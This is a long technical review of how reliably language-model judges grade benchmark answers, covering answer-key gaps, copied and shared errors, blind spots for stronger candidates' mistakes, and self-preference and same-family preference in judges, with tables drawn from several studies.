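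GPT-3.5 could also have been the better model on these questions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treated 35 models as survey respondents and compared their views with those of 2,046 people. Some small open models, including Mistral 7B, did as well as GPT-4 or better, so agreement with ordinary opinion evidently doesn't rise steadily with general ability. But the survey measured agreement with many people, whereas the CommonsenseQA key usually reflects what one question writer intended.

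The published scores therefore rule out blind guessing as the main cause of the fall and simple company favouritism as the cause of the reversal. They can't separate the effect of weaker ability from the effect of questions with more than one acceptable answer. To do that, someone would have to read the 263 CommonsenseQA answers from GPT-4 that the judge marked wrong and sort them into nonsense, sensible alternatives and answers that did match the key, which would take a day at most.

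### Regrading the same answers with other judges

In their 2026 study of model confidence, Luo and colleagues used more than one judge on CommonsenseQA answers. The main judge, Llama 3.1 8B, received the question, the reference answer and the candidate's final answer, without the reasoning, and replied "YES" or "NO".

The study doesn't say whether the candidate saw the answer options, but it calls CommonsenseQA a multiple-choice set, and the scores suggest that the options were shown. Qwen2.5 7B, before any extra training, was right on 92.5% of the half of the questions on which it was most confident. A small model is unlikely to score that high without options on a benchmark where GPT-4 scored 63% overall, unless the judge was extremely lenient.

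To check their judge, Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b regrade the same answers. They scored each training method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which rewards a model for being most confident when it is right. For N answers sorted from most to least confident, it is

AURC = (R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>N</sub>) / N

where R<sub>i</sub> is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Lower is better. RLVR trains the model only to answer correctly, RLCR also trains it to state accurate confidence levels, and RLSR, the team's own method, trains it to rank right answers above wrong ones.

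| Judge | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR | Lead of RLSR over RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The team wanted to confirm that RLSR came first, and it did under all three judges. But its lead shrank to a quarter under gpt-oss-20b, and changing the judge moved every score by more than the difference between the methods. The two larger judges were evidently stricter than Llama. Nobody checked the marks by hand, so it isn't known whether Llama was too lenient or the others too harsh.

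The judges regraded answers from CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, but each figure in the table is an average over all four sets. Separate CommonsenseQA results exist only for the Llama judge, with RLCR at 0.08 and RLSR at 0.09, so RLSR wasn't ahead even before the regrading. The averages are compatible with large changes to the CommonsenseQA marks or with none, and they can't show how well any of these judges grades that benchmark.

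### Adding the missing answers to the key

More judges don't help when the answer key leaves out correct answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) graded short answers about English and Kiswahili grammar, spelling and vocabulary by a majority vote of three judges from different developers, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The prompt allowed the judges to overlook differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing, but required them to reject any synonym that wasn't on the list of accepted answers.

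The three judges agreed unanimously on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones, and Lelièvre and colleagues found no meaningful favouritism towards any judge's own developer. The agreement figures measure how consistently the judges applied the list. If the list omits a valid synonym, three judges that follow it will all reject that synonym and still agree unanimously.

The team found such gaps during development by reading the judges' written justifications. The judges kept rejecting an answer that many candidates gave to the same question, and it turned out to be a valid synonym. A native Kiswahili speaker also reviewed the questions and edited ten, mainly to add correct answers that the automatic question writer had missed. Reviewers discarded some other questions for having more than one defensible answer.

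The same approach would suit an open-answer CommonsenseQA. If eight out of ten candidate models answer "airport" to the revolving door question, a person should decide whether to add it to the key, and all the answers can then be regraded. A person needs to decide because models also share mistakes. The method will miss a good answer that only one candidate gives, which puts an unusual but sensible model at a disadvantage.

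Some questions have too many right answers to list, so the judge needs different instructions for them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used separate judge prompts for questions with one answer, questions with several and ambiguous questions. The single-answer prompt tells the judge to reject a response that hedges with "X or Y". A human annotator following the same guidelines graded 50 answers from each model for each type of question, and agreed with the judge on 98.0% of the single-answer questions, 99.3% of those with several answers and 100% of the ambiguous ones. The questions came from other datasets, and agreement was more likely because the only annotator used the judge's own rules. Still, the results suggest that a judge can grade questions with several answers consistently once someone has identified them and written suitable rules.

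ARC-DA already lists accepted answers for ARC questions, with an average of 2.9 for each test question, and a judge could compare a response with all of them. The list is incomplete, however. When the best model in the 2021 study answered the test questions, human raters gave it 81%, but a program that measured word overlap with the closest accepted answer gave it 61.4%. A language-model judge would accept correct answers that differ from a listed one only in wording, but people would still have to find the correct answers missing from the list. CommonsenseQA appears to have no comparable human-checked open version, so a team that removes its options has to build the list itself.

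## Judging grade-school maths without a reference answer

Without an answer key, a judge can check a GSM8K answer in two ways. It can solve the problem and compare results, or it can go through the candidate's solution and look for a faulty step. Suppose a shop has 60 notebooks, sells a quarter of them on Monday and sells a third of the remainder on Tuesday, and the question is how many are left. In this invented example, a candidate writes:

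> On Monday the shop sells 60 ÷ 4 = 15 notebooks. On Tuesday it sells 60 ÷ 3 = 20 notebooks. That makes 35 sold, so 60 − 35 = 25 notebooks are left.

Every calculation is right, but the second sentence uses a third of 60 instead of a third of the remaining 45. The correct answer is 30. A judge that solves the problem itself gets 30 and rejects the answer, but one that checks the solution line by line has to compare each line with the problem, because checking only the arithmetic would miss the error.

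A judge that solves the problem independently rejects a right answer only when its own answer is wrong, and accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake as the candidate. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so this method should work well there. But judges that see the candidate's solution first often grade less accurately than their own problem-solving ability would allow.

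### GPT-4 and wrong sums in 2023

In an early test, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions from two small open models, LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 judgments, and the team counted a failure whenever it marked a wrong answer as correct.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures out of 20 |
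|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 14 |
| Solve the question first, with both answers already in the prompt | 6 |
| Compare the answers with a solution it had written separately | 3 |

The "reference" in the last row is GPT-4's own answer, so all three rows measure how well a judge grades without an official answer key.

One question asks for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The candidates answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 first declared $295 correct, then wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When given only the question, it answered 280.

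Telling GPT-4 to solve the question before grading did not always help. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One candidate correctly answered 19, while the other found the right range, from −14 to 4, but counted 20 numbers in it. GPT-4 copied the second candidate's solution, including the miscount, and marked the right answer wrong. It got 19 when it solved the question without seeing the candidates' answers. Having GPT-4 write its solution before it sees any answers prevents this copying.

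With only twenty judgments on ten questions, the drop from six failures to three could easily be chance. The drop from 14 is larger, and the copied errors offer a simple explanation for it. Independent solving may also explain why judges in Lin's study could still grade a mathematics question without the official answer.

### Two answers and four verdicts

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, ran a much larger test. They used eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both to answer problems and to judge answers. The models answered all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, 1,516 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH and 254 multiple-choice algebra questions from AQUA-RAT.

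Each judge then received a problem with two answers and chose one of four verdicts: both correct, both incorrect, only the first correct or only the second correct. The eight candidates form 36 pairs, including pairs of answers from the same model. The judges graded every pair in both orders, and the team averaged the results.

| Judge | Own score on GSM8K | GSM8K, all pairs | GSM8K, exactly one correct | MATH, all pairs | MATH, exactly one correct |
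|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.25% | 90.05% | 78.18% | 61.18% | 71.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.07% | 85.39% | 64.08% | 58.03% | 70.19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.48% | 89.20% | 76.92% | 62.36% | 79.62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 85.97% | 81.96% | 52.25% | 55.34% | 41.80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.10% | 81.92% | 56.19% | 50.70% | 57.79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.52% | 83.60% | 58.10% | 52.92% | 60.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.40% | 79.96% | 59.26% | 50.96% | 60.73% |
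| Gemma 2 2B | 37.53% | 64.33% | 27.78% | 50.35% | 22.62% |

The GSM8K figures for all pairs look good partly because both answers were usually right. Based on their scores, both candidates were right in an estimated 66% to 73% of pairs, depending on how much the candidates' errors overlapped. A judge that always answered "both correct" would therefore have beaten Gemma 2 2B. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct.

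Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 29 points lower on MATH than on GSM8K, but its ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one changed much less. When exactly one answer was correct, its accuracy fell by only six points, and all three Qwen judges did better than on GSM8K. The biggest change was in the share of pairs with two wrong answers. By the same reasoning from the candidates' scores, this share was between 4% and 12% on GSM8K and between 33% and 46% on MATH.

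The judge models rarely identified pairs in which both answers were wrong. Across the three question sets, such pairs made up at least a sixth of the total, but Llama 3.1 70B gave that verdict only 8.4% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B only 5.6%. This weakness is hard to see on GSM8K because two strong candidates seldom both get a question wrong.

Five of the eight judges would have done better on GSM8K by solving each problem themselves and comparing their answer with the two candidates. Whenever the judge's own answer is right, this comparison gives the right verdict on both. Qwen 2.5 72B would therefore have judged at least 95% of pairs correctly, instead of 85%. Similarly, Stephan and colleagues found that taking the majority of the two candidates and the judge's own answer produced more right answers, on average, than having the judge choose between the candidates.

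### Why the stronger candidate gets the benefit of the doubt

When only one of the two answers was right, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which candidate had given it. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B picked the right answer in 94.6% of 1,655 judgments when Qwen 2.5 14B was right and Gemma 2 2B was wrong. On GSM8K, when Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, it picked the right answer in only 15% of 20 judgments. Across all such pairs, the judges' accuracy rose with the gap between the overall scores of the right and the wrong candidate (r² above 0.78).

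The 15% figure is one of the lowest the team found, and the 20 judgments come from only about ten problems, each judged in both orders. Qwen 2.5 14B fails few GSM8K problems, and some of its apparent failures may be errors in the answer key. But the overall pattern is based on many more pairs, and it also appears on MATH and AQUA-RAT.

Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. Another possible explanation is that problems a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right often contain a trap, which the judge may fall into too. The judge would then prefer the stronger model's wrong answer regardless of its style. The pairwise results can't separate these explanations, because the problems that only the stronger model gets wrong are different from those that only the weaker model gets wrong.

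Stephan and colleagues tested the role of style by training simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four judges. The classifiers received either the words in the two answers or the sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. They correctly predicted 69% to 76% of the verdicts, and the team concludes that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning.

The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The four judges gave the verdict "both correct" in 50% to 55% of cases, so always predicting that verdict would have been right about half the time. Style also reveals which model wrote an answer, and vocabulary reveals whether the problem came from GSM8K or MATH. The model and the dataset are both strong predictors of whether the answer is right.

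Even a judge that checked every step perfectly would be partly predictable in this way. If the candidates' errors were unrelated, someone who knew only the question set and the two models' names could predict about 58% of a perfect judge's verdicts, compared with 41% for someone who always guessed "both correct". To show that style misleads judges, the classifiers would have to predict the judges' mistakes, which is a harder test than predicting their verdicts.

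### Marking one answer at a time

The pairwise results don't carry over directly to benchmark judging, where the judge usually marks a single answer. A judge that sees two answers can compare them. If they differ, at least one must be wrong, and if they match, both are probably right. A wrong verdict on a pair can mean that the judge accepted both answers, rejected both or swapped them, so an accuracy of 78% can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

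In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fourteen open models and GPT-4o each solve maths problems and judge solutions. Of the 2,347 problems, 600 came from GSM8K. The judge saw a problem and one solution, reasoned in writing and marked the solution correct or incorrect.

Judges accepted more of the right answers as the problems got easier. They often solved the problem themselves, so on hard problems they were more likely to make a mistake and reject a correct solution. In 39.1% of a sample of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections on hard problems, the model had made an error in its own solution. Because GSM8K problems are relatively easy, judges should seldom reject right answers to them. But most judges did not get consistently better at catching wrong answers as the problems got easier.

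The strength of the candidate mattered much more for wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the candidates on the same problems, so harder problems can't explain the difference. Compared with the pairwise results, this is better evidence that strong models' errors are harder to spot.

This is partly because weak candidates make more obvious mistakes. Their wrong solutions more often contradict themselves, contain bad arithmetic or stop without an answer. The notebook solution has none of these faults, so it resembles a stronger model's error. *CLUE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had similar trouble on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, where it rejected only 34.4% of a capable small model's wrong answers.

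The 83% is not a sound estimate for GSM8K, because the comparison included only problems that every candidate got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. That filter probably excluded most of the GSM8K problems and may have kept some with faulty answer keys.

A model that can solve a problem also won't necessarily grade answers to it accurately. Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges on those problems differed by about ten points.

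*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) shows how much grading on GSM8K can depend on how a model's judgment is measured. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers from OLMo 7B, which was right 83% of the time. When the prompt asked whether the proposed answer was correct, the Qwen model's AUROC was 0.497, no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scoring answers by the probability that the same model assigned to the final answer raised the AUROC to 0.854. The model evidently had useful information about the answer that its response to the direct question did not reflect.

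Judges that reason at length before answering look more promising. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B and 32B with extended reasoning, and both caught more wrong answers as the problems got easier. That is a good sign for GSM8K, although these judges had more trouble catching errors made by stronger models. The results combine all the maths sets, so they don't give an error rate for GSM8K.

### Finding the first wrong step

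Tests of whether a model can find the first wrong step report GSM8K separately. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions from twelve Llama and Qwen models and had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise mark the first faulty step in each, or record that there was none. They asked only for the first error because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong premise. In the notebook solution, the first faulty step is the second sentence, and the final subtraction is wrong only because of it.

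The GSM8K part has 400 solutions, half of them with the right final answer. Seven of the 200 solutions with right answers (3.5%) contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those for the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. Flawed reasoning behind right answers is therefore a small problem on GSM8K for a team that scores only final answers.

Two methods used the same GSM8K solutions. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained checkers that judge each step using the whole solution, including later steps, and their own verdicts on earlier steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) introduces PRO, which distinguishes the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began.

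| Checker | Finds the first wrong step | Recognises a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI reasoning model) | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Qwen reasoning model) | 81.6% | 95.3% |
| PRO, with four different models | 68.1–80.7% | 90.7–95.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.6% | 33.2% |

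The two reasoning models found the most errors, and o1-mini also rejected few correct solutions. GPRM, a much smaller model trained specifically as a checker, found fewer errors than Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model from 2024. Most judges tended to miss errors, but Qwen 2.5 7B instead found fault with two thirds of the correct solutions.

Locating an error is harder than rejecting an answer, because a checker that names the wrong step fails this test even though it would still have marked the solution incorrect. The first column is therefore a lower limit on how often each checker noticed an error. It follows that o1-mini accepted at most 11% of the faulty solutions.

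*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* reports a 4.8% success rate for GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with these results. GPT-5 is very unlikely to be so much worse at this task than o1-mini, so the set-up probably explains most of the gap. One possible cause is step numbering. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so a model that counted from 1 would name the wrong step nearly every time but still recognise correct solutions.

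Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested newer models on ProcessBench with extended reasoning off and on. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of the two types of accuracy in the previous table. They appear to cover all four of ProcessBench's question sets.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
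| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |

Extended reasoning helped every model, and the small ones gained most. None of the newer models reached the 87.9 that *ProcessBench* reported for o1-mini, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two studies ran their tests differently. Llama 3.3 70B, which both studies tested, scored about five points lower in the newer one.

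Newer judges may be too strict rather than too lenient. Sun and colleagues also tested models on their own set of science and logic solutions. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 marked a correct step before the first real error as wrong in 41.7% of the faulty solutions and missed the error in 18.1%. A judge that behaved this way on GSM8K would reject some correct answers. A team that checked only the judge's false acceptance rate would not notice these rejections.

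o1-mini would probably catch fewer than 89% of the mistakes made by a candidate that gets nearly all of GSM8K right, because judges miss more of the errors that strong models make. The 89% figure comes from ProcessBench, where four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer wrote two thirds of the 207 faulty GSM8K solutions and Qwen 2.5 72B wrote only two.

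## Judges that grade models of their own family

A Qwen judge may grade Qwen answers too generously. It may favor text that resembles its own, or it may make the same mistake as the candidate and so mark the wrong answer correct. A high mark can also be accurate, because the candidate's answer may simply be better.

### Telling the causes apart

In the notebook problem from the previous section, the right answer is 30, and a candidate that takes a third of 60 instead of a third of 45 gets 25. Suppose the judge has also answered 25 and now marks three wrong answers. (The 35 in the last column is the number of notebooks sold by a candidate that made the same slip and then forgot to subtract.)

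| Kind of judge | Its own answer of 25 | Another model's answer of 25 | Another model's answer of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers its own text | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Shares the mistake | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Judges this problem badly in general | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

All three judges accept their own wrong answer, so that result alone is weak evidence of favouritism. An experiment needs two controls. The first is to use only answers known to be wrong, which rules out a justified preference for better answers. The second is to change the author while keeping the question, and preferably the mistake, the same. This separates a preference for the judge's own text from the other two causes. The same design can test for family preference if a related model writes the answer in the first column.

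### Thirty-seven models without a reference answer

Lu and colleagues had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems and judge solutions without a reference answer. The nine problem sets were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, the AIME mathematics competition, the science set GPQA, two parts of MMLU and three sets of generated puzzles. The team compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

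Their main measure is verifier gain, which is precision minus solver accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and solver accuracy is the candidate's true score. If s is that score, a is the share of right answers the judge accepts and f is its false acceptance rate, then

gain = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × f) − s

If a candidate can keep trying until the judge accepts an answer, its score approaches the judge's precision as the number of attempts grows, so the gain is the improvement that this filtering can deliver. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, and the measured improvement closely followed the predicted gain. A judge that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, however often it agrees with the answer key.

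Models gained least from judging themselves, somewhat more from judges in their own family and most from judges in other families. The newest models tested, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, gained almost nothing from judging themselves.

Part of this pattern would appear even without favouritism, because verifier gain also depends on how much room the candidate has to improve. The table shows the gain in percentage points for a judge that accepts 98% of correct answers.

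| | Candidate scores 90% | Candidate scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts 40% of wrong answers | 5.7 | 18.6 |
| Judge accepts 70% of wrong answers | 2.6 | 7.7 |

A strong model that judges itself is grading a strong candidate, so the gain has to be small. The gain can be three times as large when the same model judges other families, even with identical error rates, because many of those candidates are weaker.

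False acceptance rates avoid this problem and also suggest a family effect. Better problem solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly fewer from other families. The increase could arise without favoritism, because Zhou and colleagues found that any judge has more trouble spotting a strong model's mistakes, and a stronger judge grading itself is also grading a stronger candidate. The trend for other families' answers doesn't have this flaw, because the candidates stay roughly the same as the judge changes.

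The definition of a family may hide some of the effect. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model, yet a Qwen 2.5 judge marking them counts as cross-family. A base Llama model marking a Llama model that has had further training also counts as cross-family.

### Similar solutions and reasoning training

Lu and colleagues also measured the similarity of models' solutions directly, using a text-embedding model to turn them into numerical vectors. They calculated the average similarity for 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. In both groups, judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the candidate's. A second measure of similarity, the probability that the judge assigned to the candidate's text, gave the same result.

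A judge that tends to solve problems the way the candidate does will often make the same mistake, reach the same wrong answer and so mark the candidate correct. It may also be more likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. The similarity scores can't separate these two explanations, because an embedding reflects both the wording of a solution and its content.

Reasoning training seems to widen the gap between how useful models are as judges of their own answers and of other families' answers. The team compared Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions, which hadn't yet had the reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. After training, the models solved more problems and rejected fewer right answers when judging. But they accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their gain from self-judging fell. The trained models, especially Qwen3, became more useful as judges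 of other families.

Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check finds little. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appear in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. This fits Qwen3 well, but it can't explain why Qwen 2.5, which hardly ever uses such phrases, also became worse at judging itself after training. The shrinking room for improvement may explain more of Qwen 2.5's fall in gain.

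The results also exclude every output without a boxed answer, from both candidates and judges. Base models are worse at following instructions, so this filter probably removed more of their outputs and could distort the comparison between models before and after training. Models were also limited to 8,192 tokens, so outputs cut off on hard problems before a boxed answer would have been excluded too. A benchmark has to count such answers as wrong or find another way to read them.

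### Checking helps more on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA

Judges produced higher gains on GSM8K, AIME and two of the generated puzzles than on CommonsenseQA, GPQA and the MMLU sets, in all three pairings. They also did well on the first group relative to how often models could solve the problems. Lu and colleagues show the difference in charts but don't report separate error rates for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, so the size of the difference between the two is less clear than its direction.

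Their explanation is that a mathematical solution contains material a judge can check. In the notebook problem, a judge can compare "a third of 60" with the wording of the question, even if it would have made the same mistake. On CommonsenseQA, checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it. If a judge believes that shopping malls use revolving doors for security, a candidate's claim that they do will look right, and nothing in the answer will contradict it.

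The answer key probably contributes as well. Some of the judges' "false acceptances" on CommonsenseQA may be sensible answers that differ from the key, but on GSM8K it is rarely debatable whether a sum is wrong.

ARC wasn't among the nine sets. Its questions depend mostly on science knowledge, as the GPQA and MMLU science questions do, so a judge without a reference would probably help less on ARC than on GSM8K.

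### Mistakes that models share

Shared mistakes are easiest to measure when the judge is not shown the candidate's text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, so writing style could not affect the marks.

On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

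Shared mistakes can raise the score a judge gives. In an invented example, a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and a candidate gets 70. Both are right on 65 questions, only the judge on 15, only the candidate on 5, and neither on the other 15. The judge accepts answers that match its own, so it accepts the 65 shared right answers and any of the last 15 where both chose the same wrong option. If they chose wrong options at random, they would match on 5 of those 15 on average, and the candidate would get 70, its true score. If they match on 60% of them, or 9, the candidate gets 74.

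In the Helm data, judges overstated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the scores of stronger models because these judges can't credit a right answer to a question they themselves got wrong.

Choosing a judge from another company removes only part of the problem, because the best models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. On Helm, two models from the same company matched on their errors about 2 points more often than other pairs, but each standard deviation of extra accuracy in one model added more than 5 points. On the second leaderboard, which covers open models, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, both more than accuracy added.

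Judges that do read the answers also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a higher correlation among the most accurate judges. If two judges each misgraded 20% of answers, they would both be wrong on 4% of all answers if their errors were unrelated, and on 7.4% if the correlation were 0.21.

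### A judge's own wrong answers

In other experiments, a judge chooses between its own answer and another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to find out how often a judge's preference for its own answer is justified. Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own responses with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH500 (500 competition problems), MMLU and a set of programming tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without a reference answer.

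Most of Qwen 2.5 72B's preference for its own responses on MATH500 was justified. On problems where exactly one response was right, the model was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own response was the wrong one, it still chose that response 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU. Both results can be true because the model was rarely wrong on these MATH500 problems. If it always chose its own response when that response was right, the figures imply that it was wrong on only about 4% of them.

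The 86% isn't enough to show strong favouritism, because the experiment didn't measure how often the same judge would have chosen another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added that control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. For questions the judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its response with another model's wrong response and kept the competing correct response. Any difference in the judge's votes then comes from the swap.

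The table gives the judge's average probability of voting for its own wrong answer, and how many percentage points higher this is than for another model's wrong answer.

| Judge | Own wrong answer, MATH500 | Excess, MATH500 | Own wrong answer, MMLU | Excess, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 1.4 | 43.2% | 0.9 |
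| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | 2.8 |

On MATH500 the excess was zero or negative for seven of the eleven judges. (The text gives five, but the full results show seven.) On MMLU it was positive and statistically significant for seven judges. Across all the tasks, which also included translation and summaries, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Most of it therefore came from judges being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on questions they had themselves answered incorrectly.

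The remaining excess is larger in the bigger models, but on MATH500 it is based on very few cases, with only 20 wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 72B. The replacement may also contain a different mistake from the judge's. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but less precise.

This control also changes an earlier finding about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on general instructions, and found that small models favoured themselves most. Qwen 2.5 0.5B rated its own responses better 42 points more often than the stronger models did. But a judge that picks at random chooses its own response half the time, however bad that response is. In the swap experiment on similar instructions, the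 same model chose its own inferior response 49.8% of the time and another model's inferior response equally often, so the small models were judging poorly rather than favouring themselves. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models did favour themselves, choosing their own inferior responses 9 and 12 points more often than another model's.

*Beyond the Surface* offers evidence that style matters. When another model rewrote both responses in the same style, the gap between Llama 3.1 8B's base version and the stronger models fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Since the rewriting largely kept the content, the judge had apparently been reacting to its own style. Such a preference can have little effect on a grader that sees only an extracted final number, because the number carries almost no style.

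It is less clear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made every judge less likely to choose its own wrong answer, and that judges trained for long reasoning did best. Roytburg and colleagues, using the swap control, found inconsistent effects, and Qwen judges showed more self-preference after reasoning. Both findings can be true, because reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers in general without making it any fairer between its own answers and those of other models.

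### Family preference after controls for quality

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models prefer text from their own family. No judge marked its own text. For 194 open-ended prompts, judges from each family compared every pair of candidate families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

They first show how a natural calculation goes wrong. It takes one judge and compares its support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure Qwen looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looks neutral (−0.4 points). But Qwen simply wrote the best responses and Yi the worst. The average support that judge family j gives candidate family c can be split into

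P(j, c) = μ + a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>c</sub> + γ<sub>jc</sub>

where μ is the overall average, a<sub>j</sub> is the judge's generosity, b<sub>c</sub> is the candidate's quality and γ<sub>jc</sub> is whatever is special to that combination. Comparing candidates under one judge mixes γ with b. Keeping the candidate and changing the judge removes b.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
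|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher with its own judge. The effect remained after controlling for response length, style and estimated quality. It also remained under a control based on blind human judgments, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

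Familiarity with the text accounts statistically for much of the association. Judges gave each token a typical probability of about 50% in responses from their own family, compared with 25% in responses from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because some other feature could both make a response more predictable and lead the judge to prefer it.

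Swapping the order of two responses changed these judges' choice of winner in 55% of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the same-family preference. The larger limitation for GSM8K is that the prompts had no checkable answers, so a lift of 7 points doesn't mean that a same-family judge would accept 7% more wrong answers.

### Whether a reference answer removes the effect

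Judges showed almost no favouritism toward their own model's answers in a study where they could see the reference answer. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) used questions whose answers mostly appear in an accompanying text. They counted a case of self-preference when a judge accepted its own model's answer and all six other judges rejected it, and they left out answers that matched the reference exactly.

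| Model judging its own answers | All six others reject | At least five of six reject | At least four of six reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Preference for related models was even weaker. Llama 3.1 8B stands out at 5.8%, but that isn't clear evidence of self-preference. It may be a lenient judge, and the count doesn't include how often it was the only judge to accept other models' answers.

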